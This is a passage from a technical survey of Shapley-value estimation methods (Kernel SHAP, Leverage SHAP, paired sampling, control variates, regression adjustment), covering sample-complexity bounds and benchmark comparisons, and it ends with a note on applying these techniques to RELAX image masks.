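2. Let $A$ be the matrix of these rows. All parts play the same role, so $A^{\top}A$ multiplies every vector that sums to zero by one and the same number. That number is the total weight of the coalitions that contain one given part but not another, $\sum_k\binom{d-2}{k-1}w_k$. Each of the d − 1 sizes contributes $1/(d(d-1))$, so the sum is 1/d.
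3. The pseudoinverse multiplies by d instead. The leverage score is therefore d times the squared length of the row, and since $\|z-\tfrac kd\mathbf 1\|^2=k(d-k)/d$,

$$\ell_z=w_k\,k(d-k)=\frac{1}{\binom dk}.$$

The leverage score of a coalition is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so the scores for each size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. The Shapley value also gives all sizes equal weight.

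With three patches, this is the distribution Kernel SHAP already uses, so the three-patch game cannot show a difference between the two. The distributions differ considerably when there are 20 features.

| Coalition size (d = 20) | Kernel SHAP | Leverage sampling | Geometric mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
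| 19 | 14.8% | 5.3% | 9.2% |

The last column, rescaled to add up to 100 percent over all sizes, is a compromise that two later papers use.

### The Leverage SHAP theorem

Leverage SHAP draws each coalition together with its complement and never draws the same pair twice. It then solves the constrained regression of Kernel SHAP, except that it weights each sampled coalition by $w_k$ divided by the coalition's probability of entering the sample, which corrects for the different sampling distribution.

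Let $F(\beta)$ be the regression objective over all coalitions,

$$F(\beta)=\sum_z w_k\big(v(\varnothing)+z^{\top}\beta-v(z)\big)^2 .$$

Among coefficients that sum to Δ, the Shapley values φ make it smallest. Musco and Witter prove that an expected number of evaluations of order

$$d\ln\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

is enough for the estimate $\tilde\phi$ to satisfy $F(\tilde\phi)\le(1+\epsilon)F(\phi)$ with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is a number that the user chooses, not the residual ε(z) of the regression. "Of order" leaves out a constant factor.

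The proof starts from Pythagoras' theorem. Over all coalitions, the residuals of the best fit are orthogonal to the columns of $A$, so

$$F(\tilde\phi)=F(\phi)+\|A(\tilde\phi-\phi)\|^2 .$$

It remains to show that the last term is at most $\epsilon F(\phi)$, and this takes two steps.

The first step shows that the sample determines all the coefficients reasonably well, meaning that for every vector of deviations, the weighted sum of squares over the sample is between 1/2 and 3/2 times the sum over all coalitions. A version of Bernstein's inequality for random matrices guarantees this with order $d\ln(d/\delta)$ draws. Sampling by leverage gives every draw the same maximum influence on the sampled matrix, which prevents rare coalitions from distorting it.

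The second step deals with the residuals, which are orthogonal to the columns of $A$ over all coalitions but only approximately so in a sample. This mismatch shifts the estimate. The expected square of the mismatch is at most about $dF(\phi)/N$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, which gives the term $d/(\epsilon\delta)$.

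The error of Kernel SHAP is exactly $\hat C$ times the average of $z\,\varepsilon(z)$. The first of these steps bounds the size of $\hat C$, and the second keeps the average small.

Markov's inequality also introduces the factor 1/δ, so lowering δ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the second term by ten, a much larger increase than in the RELAX bound. A standard way to avoid most of this increase is to make several independent runs, each with a failure probability of 1/4, and keep a run that lies close to more than half of the others. The number of runs then grows only with ln(1/δ), although the guaranteed error is about three times that of a single run.

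The theorem does not strictly apply to the released software. It assumes that each pair of coalitions is sampled independently, so the number of evaluations is random. The software instead fixes how many coalitions of each size it draws, so that the total matches the user's budget. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds, but leave the proof to future work.

### From the objective to the Shapley values

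A low regression objective is closely linked to accurate Shapley values, which are what a user wants. Because $A^{\top}A$ has a simple form, $\|A(\tilde\phi-\phi)\|^2$ equals $\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2/d$. An estimate that satisfies the theorem's bound therefore has a squared error of at most $\epsilon\,d\,F(\phi)$.

Musco and Witter express this relative to the size of the Shapley values with the help of a parameter γ:

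$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{F(\phi)}{\|A\phi\|^2}.$$

The numerator of γ measures the part of the game that no additive model can fit. The denominator measures what the additive model explains beyond giving every feature an equal share, and it equals $\frac1d\sum_i(\phi_i-\Delta/d)^2$. γ is zero for an additive game with unequal Shapley values. If all the Shapley values are equal, the denominator is zero and the bound does not apply.

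In the three-patch game, $F(\phi)$ is 0.016 and $\|A\phi\|^2$ is 0.0018, so γ is about 8.9. This is high compared with ordinary tabular data. On four datasets small enough for exact computation, Musco and Witter found a median γ between 0.14 and 0.40, and three quarters of the values on each dataset were below 1. They have not measured γ for images. It could be large for a similarity score that rises steeply over the first few visible cells and then levels off, because a straight line fits such a curve badly even when all cells matter equally.

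To test whether γ matters in practice and not only in the proof, they also built artificial games in which they could set its value. The relative error in the Shapley values grew with γ for Kernel SHAP, the optimised SHAP library and Leverage SHAP, while the objective error stayed flat, as the theorem predicts.

### Why no method can guarantee a small relative error for every feature

Although the bound has $\|\phi\|^2$ on its right-hand side, it does not guarantee that each score is accurate to within, say, 10 percent of its own value. No practical method can guarantee that for every game. In the game with one special coalition, the Shapley values are not zero, but they are only about $7\times10^{-16}$ in size. Without the special coalition, they would all be exactly zero. An algorithm that guarantees each score up to a constant factor would have to tell these two games apart, and if it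 can only run the model, it may need to try all $2^d$ coalitions. Musco and Witter point out that access to the inner workings of v does not remove the difficulty. If v is a logical circuit, deciding whether any input makes it non-zero is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

This failure is harmless for someone who wants an explanation, because an estimate of zero has an absolute error of less than $10^{-15}$. But it makes the parameter γ very large. With a single non-zero coalition, γ equals $1/\ell_z-1$, which is about $6.3\times10^{13}$ here, so the relative bound becomes useless.

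An absolute error bound gives a relative one if the size of the Shapley value is known in advance. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives this size for a setting where the players are datasets. In that setting, the relative error vanishes as the number of players d grows, provided the absolute error becomes small compared with ln(d)/d. There is no comparable result for predicting the importance of a given image patch.

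### A guarantee for Kernel SHAP itself

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved what are, to their knowledge, the first finite-sample bounds for the original Kernel SHAP, in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. Their theorem covers estimators that solve a regression on the sample, like Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP, and estimators that use the exact matrix, like unbiased Kernel SHAP. It allows many sampling distributions, with or without repeated coalitions.

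For a regression estimator, the whole vector of scores has an error of at most t, measured as $\|\hat\phi-\phi\|$, with probability at least 1 − δ once N is of order

$$\frac{\Gamma}{\delta\,t^2}+\eta\,\ln\frac d\delta .$$

The two terms come from the same two steps as in the proof for Leverage SHAP. If the method draws size k with probability $p_k$, and $m_k$ is the mean squared residual over the coalitions of that size, the general definitions of Chen and colleagues reduce to

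$$\Gamma=d\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\frac{m_k}{p_k\,k(d-k)},\qquad \eta=\max_k\frac1{p_k}.$$

(Their symbol for Γ is γ, which is unrelated to the γ in Leverage SHAP.) For unbiased Kernel SHAP, the second term disappears, but Γ contains v itself instead of the residuals, with an optional correction proportional to coalition size.

η is larger for Kernel SHAP than for leverage sampling because Kernel SHAP rarely draws subsets of middling size. With 20 features, η is 35.5 for Kernel SHAP and 19 for leverage sampling. In general, it is of order d ln d for Kernel SHAP and d for leverage sampling. For 49 cells and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give an η term of about 6,000 draws for Kernel SHAP and 3,600 for leverage sampling. Both figures are probably several times higher than necessary.

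With many draws, Γ matters more because the total squared error approaches Γ/N. Which distribution is better then depends on the game. Residuals at a given coalition size add to the error in inverse proportion to how often the method draws that size. With 20 features, if only the ten-feature coalitions had residuals, Kernel SHAP's distribution would need 1.9 times as many draws as leverage sampling for the same error. If only coalitions of one or 19 features had them, leverage sampling would need 2.8 times as many draws as Kernel SHAP's distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, Kernel SHAP's distribution is worse than leverage sampling by at most a factor of order ln d, but can be better by a factor of nearly d. The geometric mean of the two distributions is worse than leverage sampling by at most a constant factor.

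The guarantee is very conservative. For a 7 × 7 grid with a root mean square residual of 0.1 at every coalition size, Γ is about 4.28 for Kernel SHAP. The large-sample formula gives roughly 870 draws for a typical error of 0.01 per cell, which corresponds to t = 0.07 for the whole vector. With δ = 0.05, the first term of the guarantee is about 140,000 draws, 160 times as many. Markov's inequality accounts for a factor of 20, the allowance for a poorly conditioned sample for a factor of 4, and splitting δ between the two steps for a factor of 2.

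A user could not have calculated the figure of 140,000, because Γ depends on the residuals of all coalitions. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own bounds and of earlier ones. A user can learn from the theorem how the required number of draws grows with d, t and δ, but cannot use it to decide when to stop sampling.

Liu and colleagues study when the large-sample variance formula becomes accurate. For a bounded v, and with their small penalty on large coefficients, order $d\ln^4 d$ draws are enough for Kernel SHAP and order $d\ln^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP. Ignoring the unknown constants, that would be about 11,000 and 740 draws for 49 cells. They also assume that the variance, summed over the features, is of order d/N. This excludes the game with one special coalition, because its variance is far too small.

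### How accurate Leverage SHAP is in practice

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets with 4 to 101 features. They trained boosted decision trees because an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for trees even when there are far too many coalitions ($2^d$) to evaluate. The table gives the median of $\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2/\|\phi\|^2$ over 100 runs, with ten evaluations per feature. It omits the Iris dataset, where Leverage SHAP and the SHAP library both evaluate all 16 coalitions.

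| Dataset | Features | Kernel SHAP | Optimised SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0177 | 0.00205 | 0.00012 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0237 | 0.00367 | 0.00099 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0412 | 0.00491 | 0.00102 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0405 | 0.00848 | 0.00484 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.0207 | 0.00459 | 0.00233 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0380 | 0.00408 | 0.00232 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.00916 |

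These errors are squared, so the 0.00916 for the Communities data means that the error vector is about 10 percent as long as the vector of Shapley values.

Leverage SHAP had 50 percent less squared error than the SHAP library, averaged over the datasets and over budgets of 5 to 160 evaluations per feature. Excluding cases where both methods were exact, the reduction was about 75 percent on the datasets with 8 to 12 features and 35 percent on those with 60 or more. A grid of 49 cells is closer to the second group. If the squared error falls as 1/N, a 35 percent reduction means the library would need about one and a half times as many evaluations to reach the same error.

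These results come from the deterministic software. A version with random counts, which is closer to the theorem, performed about equally well, so the gap in the proof seems to matter little in practice.

Most of Leverage SHAP's accuracy gain over plain Kernel SHAP comes from pairing the draws rather than from the new sampling distribution. With paired draws and repeated coalitions allowed in both variants, so that only the distribution differed, the mean squared error on the four large datasets was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high with Kernel SHAP's distribution as with leverage sampling.

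The formula for Γ may explain this. An additive model with the Shapley values is exact for the empty and full coalitions, so its residuals are likely to be largest for coalitions of intermediate size. If $m_k$ is proportional to $k(d-k)$, the formula predicts a ratio of 1.61 for 60 features, 1.69 for 79 and 1.76 for 101. The measured ratios are 1.65 and 1.62 for the two datasets with 60 features, 1.66 for NHANES and 1.89 for Communities. (Pairing changes which residuals enter the formula, but not its form.) In their own tests on tree models, Chen and colleagues also found that leverage sampling was slightly better than the geometric mean and clearly better than Kernel SHAP's distribution.

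All of these models are decision trees for which exact values are available. A neural network on masked images may have its largest residuals elsewhere, for example among nearly empty images, in which case the advantage could shrink or reverse.

### Replacing 1/δ with a logarithm

Estimators that average independent terms, such as unbiased Kernel SHAP, can avoid the factor 1/δ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each score and combining the results with a union bound removes it, but adds a factor of order ln d. In *Adalina*, Li and colleagues avoid the ln d factor as well by using a concentration inequality that directly bounds the length of an average of random vectors, with a bound that does not depend on their dimension.

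If |v| is at most C for all partial coalitions, their result for unbiased estimators of the Shapley value is that

$$N\ge\frac{4\,d\,D\,C^2}{t^2}\ln\frac2\delta,\qquad D=\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{p_k\,k(d-k)},$$

draws keep the error of the whole vector below t with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as t is not too large. D is smallest when $p_k$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$, the geometric mean in the table for 20 features. It then stays below π² for every d, so the required number of draws grows only in proportion to d. With Kernel SHAP's distribution or leverage sampling, D is $2(d-1)H_{d-1}/d$, which grows as ln d. (For the original unbiased version, Li and colleagues print d ln d in place of $(d-1)H_{d-1}$, which makes their count 11 percent too low at d = 49.)

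Unlike Γ, every quantity in this bound is available to the user. If v lies between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from every output reduces C to 0.5 without changing the Shapley values. For 49 cells, t = 0.07 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 274,000 draws with the geometric mean and 322,000 with Kernel SHAP's distribution.

The bound's logarithmic dependence on δ makes little difference at this δ. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the failure probability by the variance divided by t², would give 371,000 draws with the geometric mean. At δ = 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality would give 18.5 million draws, compared with 564,000 from the logarithmic bound.

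The Adalina algorithm subtracts the average of the sampled outputs instead of a constant chosen beforehand. Li and colleagues prove that its expected squared error is at most that of the best possible constant plus a term that shrinks as 1/N². If v has a standard deviation of 0.1 over the sampled coalitions, about 740 draws give a typical error of 0.01 per cell. But the sampled average makes the terms depend on one another, which leads to a looser probability bound. For the same t = 0.07 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 2.9 million draws, over ten times as many as for the version with a fixed constant. The fixed-constant version therefore has the better probability guarantee, even though it is usually less accurate.

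Li and colleagues tested Adalina with tree models on twelve datasets, the largest with 3,072 features. It did well for most of the values they estimated, but for the Shapley value, unbiased Kernel SHAP with a correction proportional to coalition size was sometimes much better. Subtracting such a correction evidently removes more noise than subtracting a constant when the output rises steadily with the number of visible features. The tests covered only methods whose memory use grows in proportion to d, which excludes Kernel SHAP's own regression and Leverage SHAP.

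### Permutation sampling, and what each bound controls

In 2009, Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed a method that estimates the Shapley value directly from its definition, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. It adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes v. A feature's score is its average change over many such orders. Each recorded change is an unbiased estimate of that feature's Shapley value, and the orders are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. Maleki and colleagues published bounds of this kind in 2013, and *Local Shapley* (2026) gives one for the value of a single training example.

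If v lies between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. One feature then requires $2\ln(2/\delta)/t^2$ orders. With t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 74,000 orders, or 148,000 evaluations, since one feature needs only the values just before and just after it joins. Covering all 49 cells at once with a union bound raises the number to 152,000 orders. Each order then needs 48 new evaluations, or 7.3 million in total.

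That is far more than the 274,000 draws for unbiased Kernel SHAP, but the permutation bound keeps the error in every score within 0.01. The vector bound keeps only the root mean square error over the 49 cells within 0.01, so one cell could be off by as much as 0.07. Keeping every score within 0.01 under the vector bound requires t = 0.01 and 49 times as many draws, about 13 million.

| Guarantee | What it controls | Evaluations, up to a constant | What the user must know |
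|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling with Hoeffding's inequality | Absolute error of one score | $\ln(1/\delta)/t^2$ | Range of the marginal contributions |
| Permutation sampling with a union bound | Absolute error of every score | $d\ln(d/\delta)/t^2$ | Range of the marginal contributions |
| Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter) | Regression objective, relative to the optimum | $d\ln(d/\delta)+d/(\epsilon\delta)$ | Nothing for the objective, γ for the scores |
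| Kernel SHAP (Chen and colleagues) | Absolute error of the whole vector | $\Gamma/(\delta t^2)+d\ln d\,\ln(d/\delta)$ | Residuals of all coalitions |
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP with the geometric mean (Li and colleagues) | Absolute error of the whole vector | $d\,C^2\ln(1/\delta)/t^2$ | A limit C on the size of v |

Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the error of permutation sampling. The changes in v along any one order add up to Δ, so if showing another cell never lowers v, most of the changes must be small. Their variances then sum to at most 1 over all the cells, and about 200 orders, or 9,800 evaluations, are enough for a root mean square error of 0.01 per cell. A similarity score may not meet this condition, since revealing a distracting patch can turn the representation away from the original.

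## Ways to lower the variance without more model evaluations

Like subtracting a constant from every output, the techniques below lower the variance without extra model runs. They remove larger parts of $v$ from the noise, or avoid running the model on coalitions whose outputs are already known. The most effective one for Kernel SHAP changes only which coalitions the program draws.

### Paired sampling

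Paired sampling runs the model on each drawn coalition $S$ and on its complement $S^c$, which keeps exactly the parts that $S$ hides. Each pair counts as two draws, so $N$ draws give only $N/2$ independent pairs.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this can still be a good trade. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

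The odd part changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement, and the even part stays the same. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In a purely even game, let $T$ be all the players other than $i$ and the members of $S$. The complement of $S\cup\{i\}$ is $T$, and the complement of $S$ is $T\cup\{i\}$, so $i$'s contribution to $S$ is the negative of its contribution to $T$. The Shapley value gives both contributions the same weight, so they cancel.

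In unbiased Kernel SHAP, each draw contributes $v(z)$ times $u_i=z_i-k/d$, and $u_i$ also changes sign for the complement. The even part therefore cancels within every pair. Let $O_i$ and $E_i$ be the variances of $v_{\text{odd}}\,u_i$ and $v_{\text{even}}\,u_i$. For the same number of model runs, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{4H_{d-1}^2}{N}\,(O_i+E_i)\ \text{ without pairing},\qquad \frac{4H_{d-1}^2}{N}\,2\,O_i\ \text{ with pairing}.$$

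Pairing removes $E_i$ but doubles $O_i$, because there are half as many independent draws. It lowers the variance if the even part is noisier than the odd part, and at worst it doubles the variance.

For the original Kernel SHAP, the same formulas hold with many draws if the residual $\varepsilon$ replaces $v$. Pairing is more likely to help here because the regression has already removed the additive component of the model, which is odd apart from a constant. Pairwise interactions leave only an even residual, so the odd residual comes entirely from interactions among three or more parts.

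In the three-patch game, {1} has the value 0.50 and its complement {2, 3} has 0.59, so the even part is 0.545 and the odd part of {1} is −0.045. The even part is also 0.545 for the other two pairs of partial coalitions.

| | Unbiased | Unbiased, paired | Original | Original, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation per draw, patch 1 | 0.773 | 0.079 | 0.179 | 0.080 |
| Standard deviation per draw, patch 3 | 0.771 | 0.030 | 0.179 | 0.080 |
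| Standard deviation per draw, gap between patches 3 and 1 | 1.336 | 0.090 | 0.310 | 0.139 |

Pairing improves the unbiased version mostly by removing the constant, and subtracting $v(\varnothing)$ from each draw would remove it too. The original version no longer contains this constant, but pairing still cuts its variance to a fifth.

Pairing can also double the large-sample variance of the original Kernel SHAP. This happens when $v$ is 1 if an odd number of the three patches is visible and 0 otherwise. A complement's value is then always 1 minus the coalition's, so running the model on the complement adds no information.

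### Covert and Lee's theorem

Covert and Lee proposed pairing for Kernel SHAP and analysed it for the unbiased version. They compare N single draws with N/2 pairs, so the number of model runs is equal. The covariance matrix of the Shapley estimates falls by

$$\frac1N\,C\,G_v\,C^{\top},\qquad G_v=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(Zv(Z),\,(\mathbf 1-Z)\,v(\mathbf 1-Z)\big).$$

If $G_v$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $a^{\top}G_va\ge 0$ for every vector $a$, then pairing cannot raise the variance of any score or of any difference between scores. Some games do not meet this condition.

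The diagonal of $G_v$ is never negative. No part can belong to both a coalition and its complement, so $Z_i(1-Z_i)$ is always 0, and the covariance formula leaves only

$$(G_v)_{ii}=\big(\mathbb{E}[Z_i\,v(Z)]\big)^2 .$$

Pairing can raise the variance of Shapley estimates, although Covert and Lee conclude that it lowers the variance of each estimate in every game. Their conclusion does not follow, because the diagonal of $G_v$ describes the entries of the vector $b$, and the matrix $C$ mixes these entries to produce the Shapley values. Suppose that each of three patches adds 0.1 to the output and that $v(\varnothing)$ is −0.15. Pairing lowers the variance of every entry of $b$ by about 6 percent, but it doubles the variance of every Shapley estimate because this game is purely odd.

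Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing helps for the original Kernel SHAP, but they compare n pairs with n single draws. The pairs take twice as many model runs, so their result does not rule out that pairing does worse than single draws for the same number of runs.

### How much pairing saves in practice

The even part usually dominates on real models. In Covert and Lee's comparison on four tabular datasets, the original estimator needed on average about nine times as many draws without pairing as with it. The unbiased version needed 3.0, 1.9, 41 and 2.2 times as many. The factor of 41 is for the German credit data, where pairing removes the large constant that probably caused most of the noise.

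Musco and Witter measured how much each component of Leverage SHAP contributes by leaving it out. The table shows the factor by which the mean squared error changed, with ten model evaluations per feature.

| Dataset | Features | Share of all coalitions | Without pairing | With repeated coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 31% | 50 | 2.4 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 10% | 14 | 1.6 |
| Adult | 12 | 3% | 10 | 1.1 |
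| Correlated | 60 | almost 0 | 4.7 | 0.96 |
| Independent | 60 | almost 0 | 6.3 | 1.02 |
| NHANES | 79 | almost 0 | 6.6 | 0.92 |
| Communities | 101 | almost 0 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

At every budget tested, pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more. Adding pairs to the ordinary Kernel SHAP distribution gave similar gains on the four large datasets, between 4.5 and 7.0. By the formula above, these gains imply that the even part of the residuals was roughly 8 to 13 times as noisy as the odd part. The gain would be smaller for an image model with stronger interactions among many patches.

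### Games that paired sampling solves exactly

If no interaction involves more than two parts, the odd residual is zero. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired Kernel SHAP then returns the exact Shapley values once the sample determines the coefficients. That requires d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. For 49 cells, this means 96 model runs, plus one for the intact image and one for the fully hidden image.

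The result also means that if two such sets of 96 runs give different scores, the model must have interactions among three or more cells.

Fumagalli and colleagues generalise the result to regressions with interaction terms. Under paired sampling, for any odd k, a regression with interactions of up to k parts gives the same Shapley estimates as one with interactions of up to k + 1 parts. Kernel SHAP is the case k = 1, so with pairs on a 49-cell grid it gives the same estimates as a regression with all 1,176 pairwise interactions, without having to estimate them.

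Paired Kernel SHAP can give inexact scores to features that interact simply if other features in the game interact in more complicated ways. Mayer and Wüthrich built a five-feature example in which two features interact only with each other and the remaining three interact in a more complicated way. With 100 sampled coalitions and their complements, paired Kernel SHAP gave one of the first two features a score of −0.859 instead of −0.815, because noise from the other three features affected the estimate. Permutation sampling does not have this problem. One random order and its reverse gave the first two features their exact scores, although the other three were still far off.

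If the features in a game split into groups that do not interact with one another, every order of the features gives each group its exact total. Mayer and Wüthrich consider this a clear argument for permutation sampling. It matters most to users who want to find such groups. In a game with ten features, however, paired Kernel SHAP was more accurate overall for the same number of model runs. A pair of orders had a lower variance than a pair of coalitions, but by Mayer and Wüthrich's count it took ten times as many runs.

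### Sampling without replacement and stratification

The five-feature example has only 30 partial coalitions, so 200 model runs are almost seven times as many as an exact calculation needs. The estimate still has an error because some coalitions came up more often than they should have. Sampling without replacement prevents this by never drawing the same coalition twice.

Sampling without replacement helps more when the budget covers a larger share of the coalitions. With 80 runs for the eight features of the California data, Leverage SHAP evaluates all 16 coalitions of one or seven features, so these add no sampling noise. Allowing repeats made the error 2.4 times as large. This factor rises to ten or more as the budget N approaches $2^d$, where sampling without replacement becomes exact. With 60 or more features, allowing repeats made no consistent difference.

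The original Kernel SHAP can repeat many coalitions even when the total number is large, because it draws very small and very large ones so often. On a 7 × 7 grid, about 690 out of 3,000 draws show only one cell or hide only one. There are only 98 such coalitions, so about a fifth of all model runs would repeat an earlier one. A program can avoid these repeated runs by storing the outputs, or by evaluating all 98 coalitions once and giving them their proper weight. According to Musco and Witter, the SHAP library similarly evaluates every coalition of a given size if the budget allows.

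Stratification fixes in advance how many coalitions of each size to draw. This removes the noise from differences between the average contributions of each size. These averages are usually close to zero, because $z_i-k/d$ averages to zero over all coalitions of the same size. Stratification therefore removes little noise, which helps explain why Leverage SHAP was about equally accurate with fixed and random numbers of coalitions per size. On these seven datasets, the mean errors were within 16 percent of each other.

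### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity whose exact value is known and whose estimate has errors similar to those of the quantity of interest. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, take a simple approximation $g$ of the model whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly. They estimate the scores for both $v$ and $g$ from the same coalitions and correct the first estimate by the known error of the second:

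$$\tilde\phi_i=\hat\phi_i(v)-c\,\big(\hat\phi_i(g)-\phi_i(g)\big).$$

If both estimates are unbiased, the corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed $c$. The value of $c$ that minimises the variance is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of $\hat\phi_i(g)$. This leaves a variance of $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i(v))$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and removing 90 percent requires a correlation of about 0.95.

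Their approximation is a Taylor expansion of the model around the input. If the fill treats the features as independent, they use the second-order expansion, whose Shapley values have a closed formula. If the fill accounts for correlations between features, they use the first-order expansion, which requires some calculations that they can reuse for every input. They tested the method on one simulated and four public tabular datasets, with 1,000 coalitions per estimate and 50 repetitions for each of 40 inputs. In some cases, the variance fell by as much as 90 percent for dozens of features.

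Adding Goldwasser and Hooker's correction to paired sampling would not improve Kernel SHAP with a fixed fill, although they expect additional gains from the combination. The second-order expansion $g$ contains no interactions among more than two features, so paired Kernel SHAP already gives its exact Shapley values and the correction is zero. The correction can still help if the fill is random, as in their experiments, or accounts for correlations between features.

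The method is also harder to use on images. Networks with ReLU activations have no useful second derivatives, so Goldwasser and Hooker suggest replacing derivatives with the effects of large steps. On a 7 × 7 grid, that would mean hiding each cell and each pair of cells in turn, which takes 1,225 extra model runs. An expansion around the intact image may also poorly predict the model's output when half of the image is hidden.

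### Regression adjustment

Instead of deriving an approximation from the model's gradients, one can fit it to the sampled outputs. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted approximation, or surrogate, and choose its form so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. The estimate is then

$$\phi_i(\hat f)+\hat\phi_i(v-\hat f).$$

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* introduces RegressionMSR, which allows more flexible surrogates than the additive one in the original Kernel SHAP, such as boosted decision trees. In both methods, only the part of $v$ that the surrogate fails to explain contributes noise. The correction term is important because a tree ensemble may never match the model exactly, and its own Shapley values would then be wrong even with unlimited draws. Using the same draws to fit the surrogate and estimate the correction can introduce bias,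 which separate draws avoid.

Fumagalli and colleagues combine flexible regression with pairing. Their method, OddSHAP, fits boosted trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, then runs a regression with only those terms. They compared it with other estimators at about 100 model runs per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors for five of their eight test problems.

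| Problem | Features | MSR (no surrogate) | Trees without correction | RegressionMSR | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (language model) | 14 | 0.00075 | 0.00036 | 0.000031 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| ViT16 (vision transformer) | 16 | 0.00012 | 0.000046 | 0.000010 | 0.000035 | 0.000013 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.022 | 0.00042 | 0.00030 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.047 | 0.00070 | 0.00024 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
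| Crime | 101 | 36 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

RegressionMSR had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on six of the eight problems, but its error on the cancer data was nine times that of Leverage SHAP. A flexible surrogate therefore does not always improve on an additive one with paired sampling. OddSHAP had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on all eight problems.

The vision transformer is the closest of these problems to a feature extractor. On it, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP had about a third of the squared error of Leverage SHAP, using 1,705 runs out of 65,536 possible coalitions. With 49 cells and 3,000 runs, a surrogate would have about 61 runs per cell to learn from, so the gain might be smaller.

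### Running averages over batches

*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) processes the coalitions in batches of about ten per feature. After each batch, the new estimate is t times the old one plus 1 − t times an update. Here t is a fixed weight of 0.5 or 0.55, not an error tolerance. The method chooses the update to make the new estimate fit the batch's outputs, with a penalty λ on large updates. According to the paper's theorem, the variance is at most $(1-t)^2$ times that of Kernel SHAP on a single batch, which would be a quarter for t = 0.5.

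The printed formulas do not support this. The update is free to undo the averaging, and with a small penalty it almost does. For large batches, their solution gives

$$\beta^{\text{new}}-\frac{\Delta}{d}\approx\frac{a}{a+\lambda}\Big(\hat\phi-\frac{\Delta}{d}\Big)+\frac{t\lambda}{a+\lambda}\Big(\beta^{\text{old}}-\frac{\Delta}{d}\Big),\qquad a=\frac{1}{2H_{d-1}},$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the Kernel SHAP estimate from the latest batch alone. For their bike-sharing data, with 12 features, t = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the latest batch gets a weight of 0.94 and the previous estimate 0.03. The variance is only about 11 percent below that of a single batch, not 75 percent. The proof assumes that the updates vary no more than a Kernel SHAP estimate, although they have to vary more in order to offset the averaging. It ends with a weaker claim, that the variance is at most of the same order as Kernel SHAP's.

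The penalty also introduces a bias that more batches do not remove. With these settings, the estimates converge to values about 3 percent too close to the equal share Δ/d. Fan and colleagues measure agreement with Kernel SHAP by correlation, which does not change when all scores move towards their average in the same proportion. For single predictions, they report correlations between 0.91 and 0.98.

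The reported time savings are large, for example 0.52 seconds instead of 3.11 on credit data, but part of them may come from stopping too early. The stopping rule divides the variance of the successive estimates by the number of batches. That would be right if the algorithm returned the average of those estimates, but it returns the last one. The savings are also measured against Kernel SHAP without pairing.

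A program that has to work in batches can keep running totals for $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ and solve the regression once at the end. The result is identical to Kernel SHAP on all the draws, and memory use does not grow with N.

### Applying these techniques to RELAX

The papers above test their techniques on Shapley estimators, not on RELAX, and their results do not carry over automatically.

Flipping every cell of the RISE grid while keeping the same offset gives a complementary mask, in which each value $M_i$ becomes $1-M_i$. When p = 1/2, the complementary mask is as likely as the original. If the N masks are drawn in such pairs, their values at every pixel add up to exactly N/2. This removes the counting noise from the plain average, which becomes exactly half the normalised average. But the normalised average is already free of most of that noise, and with on-off masks, pairing leaves its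 variance for a single part essentially unchanged.

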